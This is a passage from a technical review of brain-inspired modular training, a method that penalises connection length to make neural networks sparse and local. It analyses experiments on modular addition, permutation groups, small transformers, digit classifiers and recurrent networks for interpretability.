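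Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting for error correction. The table shows that the modules depend on one another, but not in the way ordinary majority voting would predict. If three competent voters agree on an answer, removing one leaves two who still agree. Here, removing one module reduces accuracy to a third or less. No module alone is right much more than a tenth of the time, and a majority vote among three voters that inaccurate could not be right every time.

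The modules are better thought of as adding up graded scores. With one ring of frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.994, a lead of 0.006. Adding a ring of frequency 4 raises the lead over the next-highest score to 0.095, and a third ring of frequency 16 raises it to 1.12. (These frequencies are illustrative, not those of the trained network.) With exact cosines, even the smallest lead would give the right answer, but a small MLP only approximates them, and slight errors are enough to reverse such a small lead.

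He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found a further reason why one frequency is not enough. They analysed a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. The useful signal of a neuron with frequency $k$ carries the factor

$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi k\,(a-b)}{p}\right),$$

where $p$ is the modulus. For some pairs $a$ and $b$ this is almost zero, so the neuron contributes very little, and neurons with other frequencies have to cover those pairs. Each neuron also adds noise that depends on its phase, the point at which its wave starts. If the network has every frequency and its phases are evenly spread, most of the noise cancels. The false peaks that remain, at $2a$ and $2b$, are half as high as the true one. He and colleagues call this majority voting too, and in this looser sense the term fits.

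Their networks had far more contributors than the BIMT one. With 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, each neuron learned one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern for a more general form of modular addition. Ding and colleagues found that only three to five circles survived under weight decay. One surviving circle could not do the task, two still left a high loss, and three brought the loss close to zero. A network with only three modules is easier to read but has little redundancy, which helps explain why removing any one of them is so damaging.

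Liu and colleagues also note that the number of modules is usually odd, and take this as support for voting. An odd number would prevent ties if each module voted for a single answer, but sums of graded scores rarely tie. In Ding and colleagues' networks, the number of circles grew with the modulus and the embedding dimension, so it seems to depend partly on the network's capacity.

### Permutations of four objects

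Four objects have 24 possible orderings, and the permutations that produce them form the group $S_4$. The network receives two permutations and must output the permutation that results from applying both. Unlike in addition, order matters. Swapping objects 1 and 2 and then objects 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order. Liu and colleagues kept the training settings from the addition task, and the network again reached 100 per cent accuracy.

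Nine embedding coordinates stayed active. Coordinate 22, the easiest to understand, gives the sign of a permutation, which is +1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does. Each of the others is nonzero for only some permutations, with values close to +1 or −1 after rescaling. Liu and colleagues identify these sets of permutations with subgroups, which are closed under composition, and cosets, which are shifted copies of subgroups.

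Nine is also the number that theory seemed to predict. One can represent each permutation by the 3 × 3 matrix that moves the corners of a tetrahedron in the same way, and multiplying two matrices then combines the two permutations. Each matrix has nine entries. Liu and colleagues first describe the nine coordinates as "exactly agreeing" with this account, but their own test in the appendix contradicts the simplest version of it. They looked for a linear map $V$ and a change of basis $A$ that would turn the standard matrices $M_i$ into the learned embeddings $\mathbf{e}_i$, by minimising

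$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{24} \left|\mathbf{e}_i - V\,\mathrm{vec}(A M_i A^{-1})\right|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{24} |\mathbf{e}_i|^2} ,$$

where vec writes the nine entries of a matrix as one vector. A value of 0 would be a perfect fit, and 1 is what one gets by setting $V$ to zero. The best value was 0.56, so the standard matrices leave more than half of the embedding's squared size unexplained.

All 100 random starts of the search gave 0.56. This agreement adds little confidence, because $V$ can absorb any change of basis, which leaves an ordinary least-squares problem with one minimum. The sign coordinate alone rules out a perfect fit, because the sign equals the determinant of the matrix, which involves products of entries and can't be reproduced by a weighted sum of the nine entries.

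Liu and colleagues conjecture that the network combined several representations to get a sparser embedding than any one of them could provide. They measured sparsity with an effective dimension, defined as 2 to the power of the entropy of the table's absolute entries, scaled to sum to one. If $n$ entries have equal size and the rest are zero, the effective dimension is $n$. The learned table has 216 entries in its active coordinates and an effective dimension of about 80, compared with 120, 108 and 153 for standard matrices built from three different tetrahedra.

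However, they left out a tetrahedron that gives a sparser embedding. If the corners of the tetrahedron are alternate corners of a cube, each of the 24 matrices has three nonzero entries, all +1 or −1. The effective dimension is then 24 × 3 = 72, lower than that of the learned embedding. The network may still combine several representations, as the sign coordinate suggests, but sparsity of the embedding alone can't be the reason.

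### Small changes to the starting weights

Liu and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with a fixed random seed, adding a little noise to the starting weights. The noise had a standard deviation as low as $10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the size of a typical starting embedding entry. The modules mostly kept their positions, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the output were quite different. They conjecture that training has many branching points where a tiny difference can change its course.

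New seeds changed the graphs more, but the results still looked like trees, and many contained the same small pattern, in which three neurons in the first hidden layer feed one in the second. Liu and colleagues judged these similarities by eye.

Research on ordinary training helps explain why the modules persist better under small noise than under a new seed. Ding and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between a frequency's strength in the starting embedding and how often it survived. He and colleagues proved, for a simplified network, that the frequency with the largest starting magnitude and the best-aligned phases comes to dominate each neuron. Noise of one part in a million will rarely change how the frequencies rank at the start, whereas a new seed generates a new ranking.

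The journal version of the BIMT paper lists this sensitivity as a limitation and raises the question of whether the changes are superficial or fundamental. The answer is partly known for changes of frequency. Doubling every number modulo 59 only relabels the tokens and turns rings of frequencies 1, 4 and 16 into rings of frequencies 2, 8 and 32. Two networks that differ in this way use the same algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* adds some evidence that the trigonometric computation is what networks trained from different seeds have in common. In its networks, the part this computation left unexplained had a correlation of only 0.235 between initialisations.

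A different number of modules, or different wiring between the second hidden layer and the output, is not a relabelling of this kind. A single graph therefore shows one way to carry out the algorithm, but not which connections another run would also have produced. Mathematics settled this question for modular addition, but for an unfamiliar task one would have to train several networks and look for the parts that recur.

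## Extending the wiring cost to attention and the residual stream

The networks in the algebra tasks were MLPs with embeddings. A transformer also has attention layers and a residual stream, and both restrict which swaps leave the model's outputs unchanged. Liu and colleagues set out rules for transformers in a short appendix and tried them on one small model.

### What the penalty covers

Liu and colleagues penalise every trained matrix that multiplies a vector. This covers the embedding and unembedding matrices, the four attention projections and both MLP matrices. The wiring cost works as it does in an MLP. Softmax and the dot product of queries and keys have no trained parameters, so the penalty does not apply to them.

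| Part of the transformer | Penalty | Swaps that leave the outputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and unembedding | Yes | Residual channels, in step with the rest of the model |
| Query and key matrices | Yes | Channels within a head, queries and keys together |
| Value and output matrices | Yes | Value channels within a head, with the matching columns of $W_O$ |
| Whole heads | Through their matrices | Any two heads in the same layer |
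| MLP matrices | Yes | Any two hidden neurons in the same layer |
| Softmax and query-key product | No parameters | None of their own |
| LayerNorm | Removed from the model | None of its own |

In the transformer experiment, each row of units had a width of $A = 2$, and the gap between rows was $y_* = 0.5$. The residual stream had 32 channels, so channel $j$ sat at $j/16$. A connection from it to unit $k$ in another row of 32 has the length

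$$d_{jk} = \frac{|j-k|}{16} + 0.5 .$$

The lengths range from 0.5 to about 2.44, so a weight on the longest connection adds almost five times as much to the penalty as an equal weight on a straight one.

The appendix doesn't specify where to place a layer's queries, keys and values relative to one another. The natural choice is to put query channel $j$ and key channel $j$ in the same place, because the dot product multiplies them. The pair then has one position and two sets of incoming weights. If the query channel reads residual channel 2 and the key channel reads residual channel 30, the two connections have a combined sideways length of at least 28 steps, wherever the pair sits. A head that compares two different kinds of information therefore has a high wiring cost unless they are in neighbouring channels of the residual stream.

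Some routes through a transformer have no wiring cost. Attention moves values between tokens in proportions that are activations rather than weights, so the move is not penalised, however far apart the tokens are. The penalty therefore encourages locality among the model's units but not among tokens. The residual stream also carries each channel past a layer by addition, with no weight to penalise.

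The embedding matrix is a harder case than the table suggests. Looking up a token's embedding is the same as multiplying the matrix by a one-hot vector, so the matrix counts as a linear layer. But as in the algebra tasks, tokens have no spatial positions from which to measure length. This problem didn't arise in the transformer experiment because the inputs were numbers. Designers of a language model would have to fall back on L1 for the embedding matrix or let swaps sort a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

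### Swaps inside an attention layer

In an MLP, any two hidden neurons in the same layer can swap places. For attention, Liu and colleagues allow swaps only between channels within the same head or between whole heads in the same layer. This restriction follows from the attention formulas, which also determine which matrices have to move together.

Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Its transpose undoes the reordering, so $P^\top P$ is the identity. Applying $P$ to both the queries and the keys of a head leaves every score unchanged:

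$$(P W_Q h_t)\cdot(P W_K h_s) = h_t^\top W_Q^\top P^\top P\, W_K h_s = q_t \cdot k_s .$$

Row $j$ of $W_Q$ and row $j$ of $W_K$ must therefore move together. Suppose a head has two channels, with query $(1, 2)$ and key $(3, 1)$. The score is $3 + 2 = 5$. Swapping the channels in both gives $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, and the score is still 5. Swapping them in the query alone gives $6 + 1 = 7$, which changes how much attention the token receives.

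The values follow a separate rule because they never meet the queries or keys channel by channel. The attention shares multiply a whole value vector, and $W_O$ then maps the result back to the stream. For a second permutation matrix $R$,

$$(W_O R^\top)(R\, W_V) = W_O W_V ,$$

so row $j$ of $W_V$ moves with column $j$ of $W_O$. (In code that stores vectors as rows, the column becomes a row.) The value channels can take any order, whatever the order of the queries and keys.

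Channels can't move between heads because each head applies its own softmax. Suppose a second head has query $(0, 1)$ and key $(2, 2)$, for a score of 2. Swapping the first head's second query-key channel with the second head's first channel changes their scores from 5 and 2 to 3 and 4. The total is still 7, but each head's softmax uses only that head's scores, so both heads now distribute their attention differently. Swapping the two whole heads doesn't change the layer's output, because the layer adds up what its heads write to the residual stream.

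These rules determine the number of equivalent arrangements. A head of width $d$ has $d!$ orders for its query-key channels and $d!$ for its value channels. With $H$ heads, which can themselves take any order, the total is

$$H!\,(d!)^{2H} .$$

If channels must stay within their heads, two heads of width four have $2 \times 24^4 = 663{,}552$ arrangements. If channels could cross heads, the eight query-key channels and the eight value channels could each take any of 8! orders, giving about 1.6 billion arrangements, or 2,450 times as many.

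Fewer arrangements make it harder to shorten connections. If a head reads from residual channels at both ends of the stream, swaps can't move its left-hand channels to another head on the left. They can only move the whole head or reorder the stream. Some recent designs restrict swaps further. Many language models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of query and key channels, each pair at its own speed, so the two channels in a pair must stay together and keep their speed when they move. In other models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so a head can change groups only if its keys and values move with it.

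### One order for the residual stream

Each layer of an MLP can have its own order. The residual stream is different because every layer adds its output to the same vector. If a layer receives $h$ and adds $u$, the stream becomes $h + u$. Reordering the channels of $u$ but not those of $h$ would add the wrong numbers together. One permutation has to apply throughout:

$$P(h + u) = Ph + Pu .$$

Reordering the residual stream's channels requires reordering the columns of every matrix that reads from the stream and the rows of every matrix that writes to it. In each layer, the query, key, value and first MLP matrices read from the stream, and the attention output and second MLP matrices write to it. Exchanging two channels therefore affects 14 matrices in a two-layer transformer and 74 in a 12-layer one, including the embedding and unembedding, compared with two when exchanging neurons in an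 MLP.

The order is also a compromise between layers. For example, suppose a stream has four channels, $a$ to $d$, one step apart. In the first MLP, one neuron combines $a$ with $b$, and another combines $c$ with $d$. In the second, one neuron combines $a$ with $c$, and another $b$ with $d$. The combined sideways length of a neuron's two input connections is at least the distance between its inputs. If each layer had its own order, all four pairs could be neighbours, and the minimum total would be 4 steps. But the pairs form a loop, $a$–$b$–$d$–$c$–$a$, and no single order on a line makes them all neighbours, so the minimum total for a shared order is 6. As more layers add more pairs, the advantage of any one order over a random order probably shrinks.

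The wiring cost allows a two- or three-dimensional layout, which would give each channel more neighbours. This would reduce the compromise but not remove it.

The sparsity part of the penalty is also a poor fit for the residual stream. Dense models are thought to represent more features than they have channels by superposition, which spreads each feature over many channels. An L1 penalty pushes features onto single channels, for the same reason that it favours rings lined up with the coordinates, so the model runs out of channels sooner. Swapping channels doesn't help, because it only changes which channels are adjacent.

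### Why LayerNorm had to go

Most transformers rescale the residual vector before a layer reads it. The classic method is LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{h_j - \mu}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_j ,$$

where $\mu$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are trained parameters. Liu and colleagues write that normalising features "contradicts the goal of sparsity", and they took LayerNorm out of their model.

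A four-channel example shows the conflict. If the stream holds $(3, 0, 0, 0)$, the mean is 0.75. With every $\gamma_j$ at 1 and every $\beta_j$ at 0, LayerNorm returns about $(1.73, -0.58, -0.58, -0.58)$, so the next layer receives nonzero values from the three empty channels. If the second channel's input rises from 0 to 1, LayerNorm returns about $(1.63, 0, -0.82, -0.82)$. The second channel's output is now zero, and the other three outputs have changed even though their inputs did not.

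LayerNorm doesn't rule out sparse weights, because the next matrix can still give a channel zero weights. But it makes a graph of those weights misleading, because every normalised channel depends on all the others and the graph doesn't show this. The wiring cost doesn't penalise this dependence either, however far apart the channels are.

LayerNorm also gives the model an easy way to reduce the penalty without removing any connections. Halving every weight and bias that writes to the residual stream halves the residual vector, and LayerNorm scales it back up. The predictions hardly change, but the wiring cost of the embedding, the attention output matrices and the second MLP matrices falls by half.

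Swaps would still work with LayerNorm, because the mean and variance don't depend on the order of the channels. Each swap would only need to move $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ along with channel $j$.

The same appendix reports that removing layer normalisation "works fine" for a two-layer transformer, and leaves a principled solution to future work. Deep language models generally need some normalisation to train stably, so removing it is unlikely to work in a larger version of the experiment. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers use RMSNorm, which keeps zeros at zero because it divides by the vector's size without subtracting the mean.

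### In-context linear regression

The one transformer in the paper had to work out a straight-line rule from a single example. Each sequence contains a number $x_1$, its partner $y_1 = w x_1$ and a new number $x$, and the model has to predict $y = wx$. The slope $w$ differs from sequence to sequence, so the model can't store it in its weights. It has to compute something equivalent to

$$y = \frac{y_1}{x_1}\,x .$$

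This is linear regression with one input dimension and one training example. Researchers call it in-context learning because the model learns the slope from its input sequence.

The transformer had two layers, each with attention and an MLP, one attention head, and a residual stream of 32 channels. Liu and colleagues trained it for 40,000 steps, raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.01, 0.1 and then 0.3, with 10,000 steps at each value. They did not lower $\lambda$ again near the end, as they had in the formula and algebra tasks. In each search for swaps, they considered the 30 most important units of each layer. For a row of 32 units, this covers all but one of the 496 possible swaps.

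In the preprint, Liu and colleagues reported a loss of 0.000072 without BIMT and 0.00018 with it. The journal version has averages over five seeds, an L1 baseline and Newman's modularity score:

| Training | Loss | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.000078 | 0.085 |
| L1 | 0.000072 | 0.083 |
| BIMT | 0.00018 | 0.161 |

BIMT raised the loss by a factor of 2.3, but from a very low level. The typical error grew from about 0.009 to 0.013, which is roughly 1 per cent of a typical answer or less. With L1 alone, the loss was slightly lower than with no penalty, but the difference is well within the spread between seeds.

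In the modularity column, the transformer differs from the earlier tasks. L1 alone produced about three-quarters or more of the rise in modularity on the three formulas, 71 per cent on modular addition and 48 per cent on permutations. On the transformer it produced none, and the whole gain came from adding the length penalty and swaps. Swaps can't raise the score directly, because modularity depends on which units connect and not on where they sit. The length penalty must have been responsible, perhaps with swaps helping by giving it better layouts.

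That is the best evidence for locality in any of these tasks, but as in the five-way comparison, the length-weighted penalty may simply have been stronger. The average connection between two rows of 32 units is about 1.17 long in this layout, compared with 0.5 under plain L1. If both runs used the same $\lambda$, a stronger plain L1 penalty might have raised modularity too. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), which applies a distance-weighted L1 penalty to networks with trainable neuron positions, avoids this problem by dividing every distance by the mean distance, which keeps the overall strength close to that of plain L1. Doing the same for BIMT would be easy and make the comparison much fairer.

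The transformer's modularity also remained low, at 0.161, which is similar to the 0.145 to 0.207 range for the formula networks trained with no penalty. Scores for networks of different sizes and designs aren't strictly comparable, but BIMT clearly did not split this transformer into separate parts as neatly as it split the first formula network.

Liu and colleagues used the graph of the trained model to look for the slope, $w$. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues had already shown, in the 2022 work that inspired the task, that a transformer encodes the slope in its activations, but it is difficult to find where in a dense model. The BIMT model had few active residual channels to search. Several correlated with $w$, but none determined it alone. Plotting channel 8 against channel 9, or channel 11 against channel 19, separated sequences by slope, although the relationship was curved. Channels 8 and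 9 are neighbours, as one would hope, but channels 11 and 19 are eight places apart, a sideways distance equal to the gap between two rows.

This is convenient, but it is only part of an explanation. The published graph covers just the last block and leaves out its dependence on earlier blocks through attention. It can't show how information about $x_1$ and $y_1$ reaches the final token, how the model divides one by the other, or how it multiplies the slope by $x$. There is also no ablation of the four channels, unlike in the modular addition task, so the only evidence for their role is a correlation.

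In a variation, the model received values of $x_1$ between −1 and 1. Its predictions were good when $x_1$ was far from zero and bad when it was close. This is unsurprising because if $x_1 = 0.01$, slopes of 1 and 2 give values of $y_1$ that differ by only 0.01, and at exactly zero every slope gives the same $y_1$. Three residual channels (9, 13 and 23) correlated with the slope in this model. The plane of channels 9 and 23 fell into four regions, with abrupt changes of slope at the borders. No network could succeed at zero itself, so the failure isn't evidence against BIMT. Liu and colleagues don't report the error of an unpenalised transformer on the same inputs, which would be needed to tell whether sparsity made the predictions worse.

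The preprint and the journal version both contain contradictory ranges for the original experiment. The main text gives a range of 1 to 3 for $w$ and −1 to 1 for $x$, but the appendix gives 1 to 3 for $x$, chosen to keep $x_1$ away from zero. The appendix is probably right, because with the main text's ranges the original experiment would already have had the problem that the variation was meant to introduce. The main text may have swapped $w$ and $x$, which would also explain why a note there attributes the trouble near zero to the range of $w$.

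The experiment used only one head, so it did not test the rules about swapping heads or moving channels between them. It tested the shared order of the residual stream, but over only two layers, where sharing an order requires the least compromise. It did not use text, a vocabulary or LayerNorm.

### Tests on larger models

Liu and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether fine-tuning large language models with BIMT would make them more interpretable. They doubted that drawing the connection graph would be much use for large networks, and suggested building in a hierarchy so that complicated modules break down into simpler ones. No study published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have tried to answer the question by training a language model with a penalty on connection length, though informal experiments may exist.

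Research on wiring length has continued in other kinds of network. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests whether BIMT helps find circuits, though not in a language model. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* (2025) reports that networks trained with a wiring cost can reproduce the spread of connection lengths in the nervous systems of a sea squirt and a roundworm. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) uses the measured positions and connections of nearly 12,000 cortical neurons to regularise recurrent networks on three decision tasks.

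Studies of language models have borrowed from the brain in other ways. Zhang et al. (2025), in *Brain Network Science Modelling of Sparse Neural Networks*, trained models of the LLaMA family with 30 per cent of the usual connections and matched or beat dense versions at language modelling, but their aim was performance. *TopoLM* (2024) lays out the units of a GPT-2-style model on a grid and penalises activations instead of weights. Gao and colleagues limit the number of nonzero weights but ignore the length of the connections.

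Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, came closest to a larger test. They divide the inputs and outputs of a matrix into clusters and reward the model for keeping its weights inside them. Their measure of clusterability is

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{I}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2} ,$$

where $\mathbb{I}_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ belong to the same cluster and 0 if not. Training minimises the prediction loss minus $\lambda C$. The quantity $1 - C$ resembles a wiring cost with just two lengths, 0 inside a cluster and 1 between clusters. But it squares the weights and divides by their total, so shrinking all of them together gains nothing, and a cluster can stay completely dense inside.

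Their first transformer had one layer, four heads, 128 residual channels and, like the BIMT transformer, no LayerNorm. It learned to solve addition modulo 113 with every component fully split into four clusters. The frequencies in its embeddings resembled those of ordinary networks, which suggests that it computed the sum in the usual trigonometric way. This is good evidence that attention with several heads can work under a strict form of locality, at least on a task this small.

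Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the language models GPT-2 and Pythia on part of Wikipedia and clustered only the MLP matrices. With four clusters, the clusterability of the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) rose from 0.24, about chance, to 0.97 after two passes through the data. They assigned the clusters arbitrarily, as blocks of adjacent units, and used no swaps. Better starting clusters brought no lasting benefit.

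Here gradient descent concentrated almost all of a trained model's squared weight inside blocks that played no part in its original training, although the case for swaps rests on the idea that gradient descent is bad at moving a neuron's function elsewhere. Both can be true, because a penalty with a few large blocks gives each neuron hundreds of acceptable partners, while BIMT penalises the nearest connections least. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of texts may also be able to drop many connections that it needed for other texts.

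The gains in interpretability were mixed. Golechha and colleagues measured circuits by removing connections that didn't contribute to a prediction and counting those left. On a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61 per cent more parameters than the clustered network's. They found similar results for handwritten digits, but did not measure circuits in the language models because the search takes a lot of computation.

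They also tested whether the clusters had separate functions by switching off either one cluster at a time or all but one. In the image network, some clusters handled particular classes almost alone, but so did arbitrary groups of units in the ordinary network. In a billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the clusters did not specialise by topic, and the clustered version performed worse. In GPT-2, a single cluster usually couldn't make the right prediction alone. They interpret another GPT-2 test one way in the main text and the opposite way in the appendix, so it's best to set that test aside. They conclude that the clusters do not yield the expected interpretability benefits.

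Separate weights evidently don't guarantee separate functions, so judging modularity from the weights alone can mislead. The result doesn't necessarily apply directly to BIMT, though. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the penalty split each MLP into four parallel clusters, each reading from and writing to its own quarter of the residual stream. The attention layers in between had no penalty and, like LayerNorm, could mix the quarters again. A cluster in one layer therefore had no particular tie to the cluster in the same position in the next layer, and there was little reason for either to develop a recognisable function.

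Extending the clusters to the whole model would also reduce its capacity. Using a standard result about high-dimensional spaces, Golechha and colleagues estimate that $n$ dimensions can hold roughly $e^{\epsilon^2 n/8}$ nearly perpendicular directions, where $\epsilon$ sets how much overlap is acceptable. If each feature must stay within one of four clusters, the exponent falls to a quarter of its value. For the 768 channels of the smallest GPT-2 and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the estimate drops from about 26 billion directions to about 1,600 across all four clusters. These are crude bounds, not counts of the directions a model uses, but losing capacity would harm a language model most in the residual stream.

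## What locality adds to sparsity in image and recurrent networks

Two studies of non-transformer networks have compared a wiring-length penalty with plain L1 on tasks larger than the formulas and algebra problems. Jatin Nainani's *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* looks for circuits in a handwritten-digit classifier. *Growing Brains*, by Liu, Khona and colleagues, trains a recurrent network on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments.

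### A classifier whose inputs have positions

Nainani's classifier follows an experiment in the original BIMT paper, which used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. Unlike tokens, pixels have natural positions, so Liu and colleagues arranged each layer of an MLP as a flat sheet, stacked the sheets in three dimensions, and left the pixels out of the swaps. During training, the network dropped its connections to the pixels around the edge, which are always blank. The swaps also moved the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, probably because the digits look alike.

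Over five seeds, average accuracy was 98.5 per cent with no penalty, 98.4 with L1 and 98.2 with BIMT, differences about the size of the spread between seeds. Modularity was 0.073 with no penalty, 0.099 with L1 and 0.238 with BIMT. L1 alone produced about a sixth of BIMT's improvement in modularity, compared with three-quarters or more on the formulas.

As in the transformer experiment, the length-weighted penalty may simply have been stronger. But *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* scales its distances to keep the two penalties comparable, and its results suggest that strength isn't the whole explanation. Its networks with a distance cost became steadily more modular as the penalty grew, while the modularity of those without one seemed to peak at weaker penalties. Plain L1 had the stronger effect on clustering, a separate measure of how densely a unit's neighbours connect to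 one another.

Higher modularity did not make the digit classifier easy to interpret. A reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper remarked that this network was already harder to interpret than the smaller ones. Liu and colleagues plotted the incoming weights of the 38 strongest first-layer neurons and saw patterns more complex than simple edges, but they did not work out what each neuron detects. An automated search for circuits is one way to go further.

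### Activation patching with an 8 and a 3

Activation patching copies part of a network's activity from one run into another to find out which parts matter for a behaviour. Nainani wanted the neurons that detect closed loops, and compared images of an 8 with images of a 3, which has a similar shape but no closed loops. The search works as follows:

1. Run the network on the 8 (the clean input) and save every activation and the ten output scores, or logits.
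2. Run it on the 3 (the corrupted input), but give one neuron the activation it had for the 8. Later layers then compute their activations from this altered state.
3. Measure how far the resulting logits are from those for the 8:

$$D_i = \left\lVert z_{\text{patched},\,i} - z_{\text{clean}} \right\rVert_2 .$$

4. Repeat this for every neuron, and keep the $K$ neurons in each layer with the smallest average distance.

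For example, suppose the scores for "3" and "8" are (0.1, 0.9) on the clean image and (0.9, 0.1) on the corrupted one, a distance of 1.13. If patching one neuron changes the corrupted scores to (0.6, 0.4), the distance falls to 0.71 and the neuron is a good candidate. Patching another neuron might give (0.88, 0.12), which leaves the distance at 1.10, so that neuron probably matters little.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this direction denoising and explains that it finds activations sufficient to restore a behaviour. Noising does the reverse, copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean one to find which of them break the behaviour. Nainani avoided noising because it can miss neurons that have backups elsewhere in the network. Denoising one neuron at a time can similarly miss neurons that restore the behaviour only in combination.

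Nainani calls the distance "logit difference", a term that usually means the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses it this way, as in "Paris" minus "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Nainani's version covers all ten digits and depends on the scale of the logits, so doubling every output would double the distance without changing any prediction.

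It's also uncertain whether the search finds loop detectors. An 8 has ink on its left side where a 3 has none, so a neuron that responds to ink there could score as well as a loop detector. The second pair, 6 and 5, has a similar problem. A loop detector should also respond to 0 and 9, but the study reports no such test. The main pair for straight lines was 4 and 9, although a 9 often has a straight stem too.

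### Smaller circuits and better circuits

Nainani trained one network with each of the five methods from the earlier toy comparison. The logit differences below compare each finished circuit with its full network, so lower is better. Circuit sparsity is the share of connections left out of the circuit.

| Training | Circles: logit difference | Circles: circuit sparsity | Lines: logit difference | Lines: circuit sparsity |
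|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 86.4% | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 95.5% | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.6% |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 96.3% | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 95.8% |
| L1 and length | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 98.2% | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.1% |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 98.6% | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.4% |

BIMT has the best figure in every column. On circles, its interval doesn't overlap any of the others. On straight lines, its lead over L1 is only 0.05 and the intervals overlap almost completely.

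The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, since they come from 50 random samples of 500 images each and reflect only the choice of images. The network trained with L1 alone and the one trained with L1 and swaps give a rough idea of that variation. Swaps should barely affect training under a plain L1 penalty, so these are close to being two runs of the same method. Their logit differences are 0.39 apart on circles and 0.31 apart on lines, with a different network ahead on each task. BIMT's lead of 0.52 over L1 and length on circles isn't much bigger than these gaps. Its lead of 1.07 over L1 on the same task is more convincing, but it still compares only two networks.

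These distances would be easier to judge if the study reported the size of the logits. Liu and colleagues trained their MNIST classifier with a squared-error loss. If the targets are 1 for the right digit and 0 for the rest, ideal outputs for an 8 and a 3 are about 1.41 apart, so a distance of 1.27 would be a poor match, though it could be a good one if the logits are larger. Accuracy is easier to interpret. On images of 3s and 8s, BIMT's circle circuit was right 97.04 per cent of the time and L1's 96.08 per cent, which Nainani describes as comparable.

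L1's circle circuit keeps about three times as many connections as BIMT's, a difference much larger than the gap between the two L1 runs. The length penalty accounts for most of this difference, and swaps reduce the number of connections slightly further.

However, a sparser network will tend to have sparser circuits whether or not they are easier to understand. The dense network's circuits have the same sparsity on both tasks, as one would expect if the search keeps a fixed number of neurons and counts the nonzero connections between them. If the search keeps the same number of neurons in all five networks, about a third of the possible connections between them are nonzero in L1's circle circuit and a tenth in BIMT's. This difference largely reflects how sparse the networks themselves are, and Nainani acknowledges that already sparse networks produce sparser circuits. A fairer test would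 strengthen the L1 penalty until both networks had the same number of connections and then compare their circuits. OpenAI's research on weight-sparse transformers also uses circuit size to measure interpretability.

Nainani raises the related concern that if training removes too many connections, each remaining neuron may have to represent several unrelated features. A circuit could then be small but still hard to understand. The study doesn't test this.

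The claim that BIMT speeds up the search is even weaker. The search took 93.8 seconds for circles and 84.5 for lines in the BIMT network, and the other networks took 0.6 to 2.8 per cent longer. Nainani attributes the gain to a smaller search space, but the search patches every neuron regardless of how many connections it has. On lines, the network with L1 and swaps took slightly longer than the dense one. When classifying 500,000 images, BIMT was 1.7 per cent slower than L1 (65.8 seconds compared with 64.7). Patching consists mostly of the same kind of forward pass, so such small differences in opposite directions are probably timing noise. A method that tests connections one by one and skips the zeros could gain much more from a sparse network.

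For the digit classifier, locality clearly made the circuits smaller, and it may have made them match the full network better on one of the two tasks. It is still unknown whether a person would understand these circuits better.

### The cost of swapping

Nainani found that BIMT's extra memory use came mainly from swapping, though he had expected it to come from storing the neurons' coordinates. The two networks with swaps needed almost 1.5 times as much memory during training as the others. Swaps also lengthened training "drastically", more than the distance calculation, but Soligo and colleagues found a total slowdown of only 17 per cent, mostly from the penalty.

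The swap search needs too little arithmetic to explain a drastic slowdown. Suppose every layer has $n$ neurons. Each candidate swap involves about $4n$ weights, so a search over $k$ important neurons involves about $4kn^2$ per layer. Training on one example takes about six operations for each of the $2n^2$ weights around that layer. With $k = 30$, as in the MNIST experiment, a search therefore needs roughly as much arithmetic as training on a few dozen examples, and it runs only once every 200 steps. The slowdown more likely comes from code that tries the swaps one at a time, which uses a GPU poorly. If so, better code could remove most of the slowdown, and swap time need not rule out larger models.

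### Twenty tasks on a grid of neurons

A recurrent network processes a sequence by applying the same weights at every time step. Its hidden neurons connect to one another, so their activations $h_t$ depend on the previous ones as well as on the new input $u_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = \phi(W h_t + W_{\text{in}} u_t + b^h), \qquad o_{t+1} = W_{\text{out}} h_{t+1} + b^o ,$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function.

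In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues trained such a network on 20 simple tasks based on experiments with rodents and monkeys, such as responding towards a stimulus, away from it, or after a delay. Many of the tasks share steps, so the network can reuse the same group of neurons for several tasks. The input has 53 numbers: two sets of 16 for the stimuli, 20 to identify the task, and one to indicate when the network should hold still. The output has 17 numbers.

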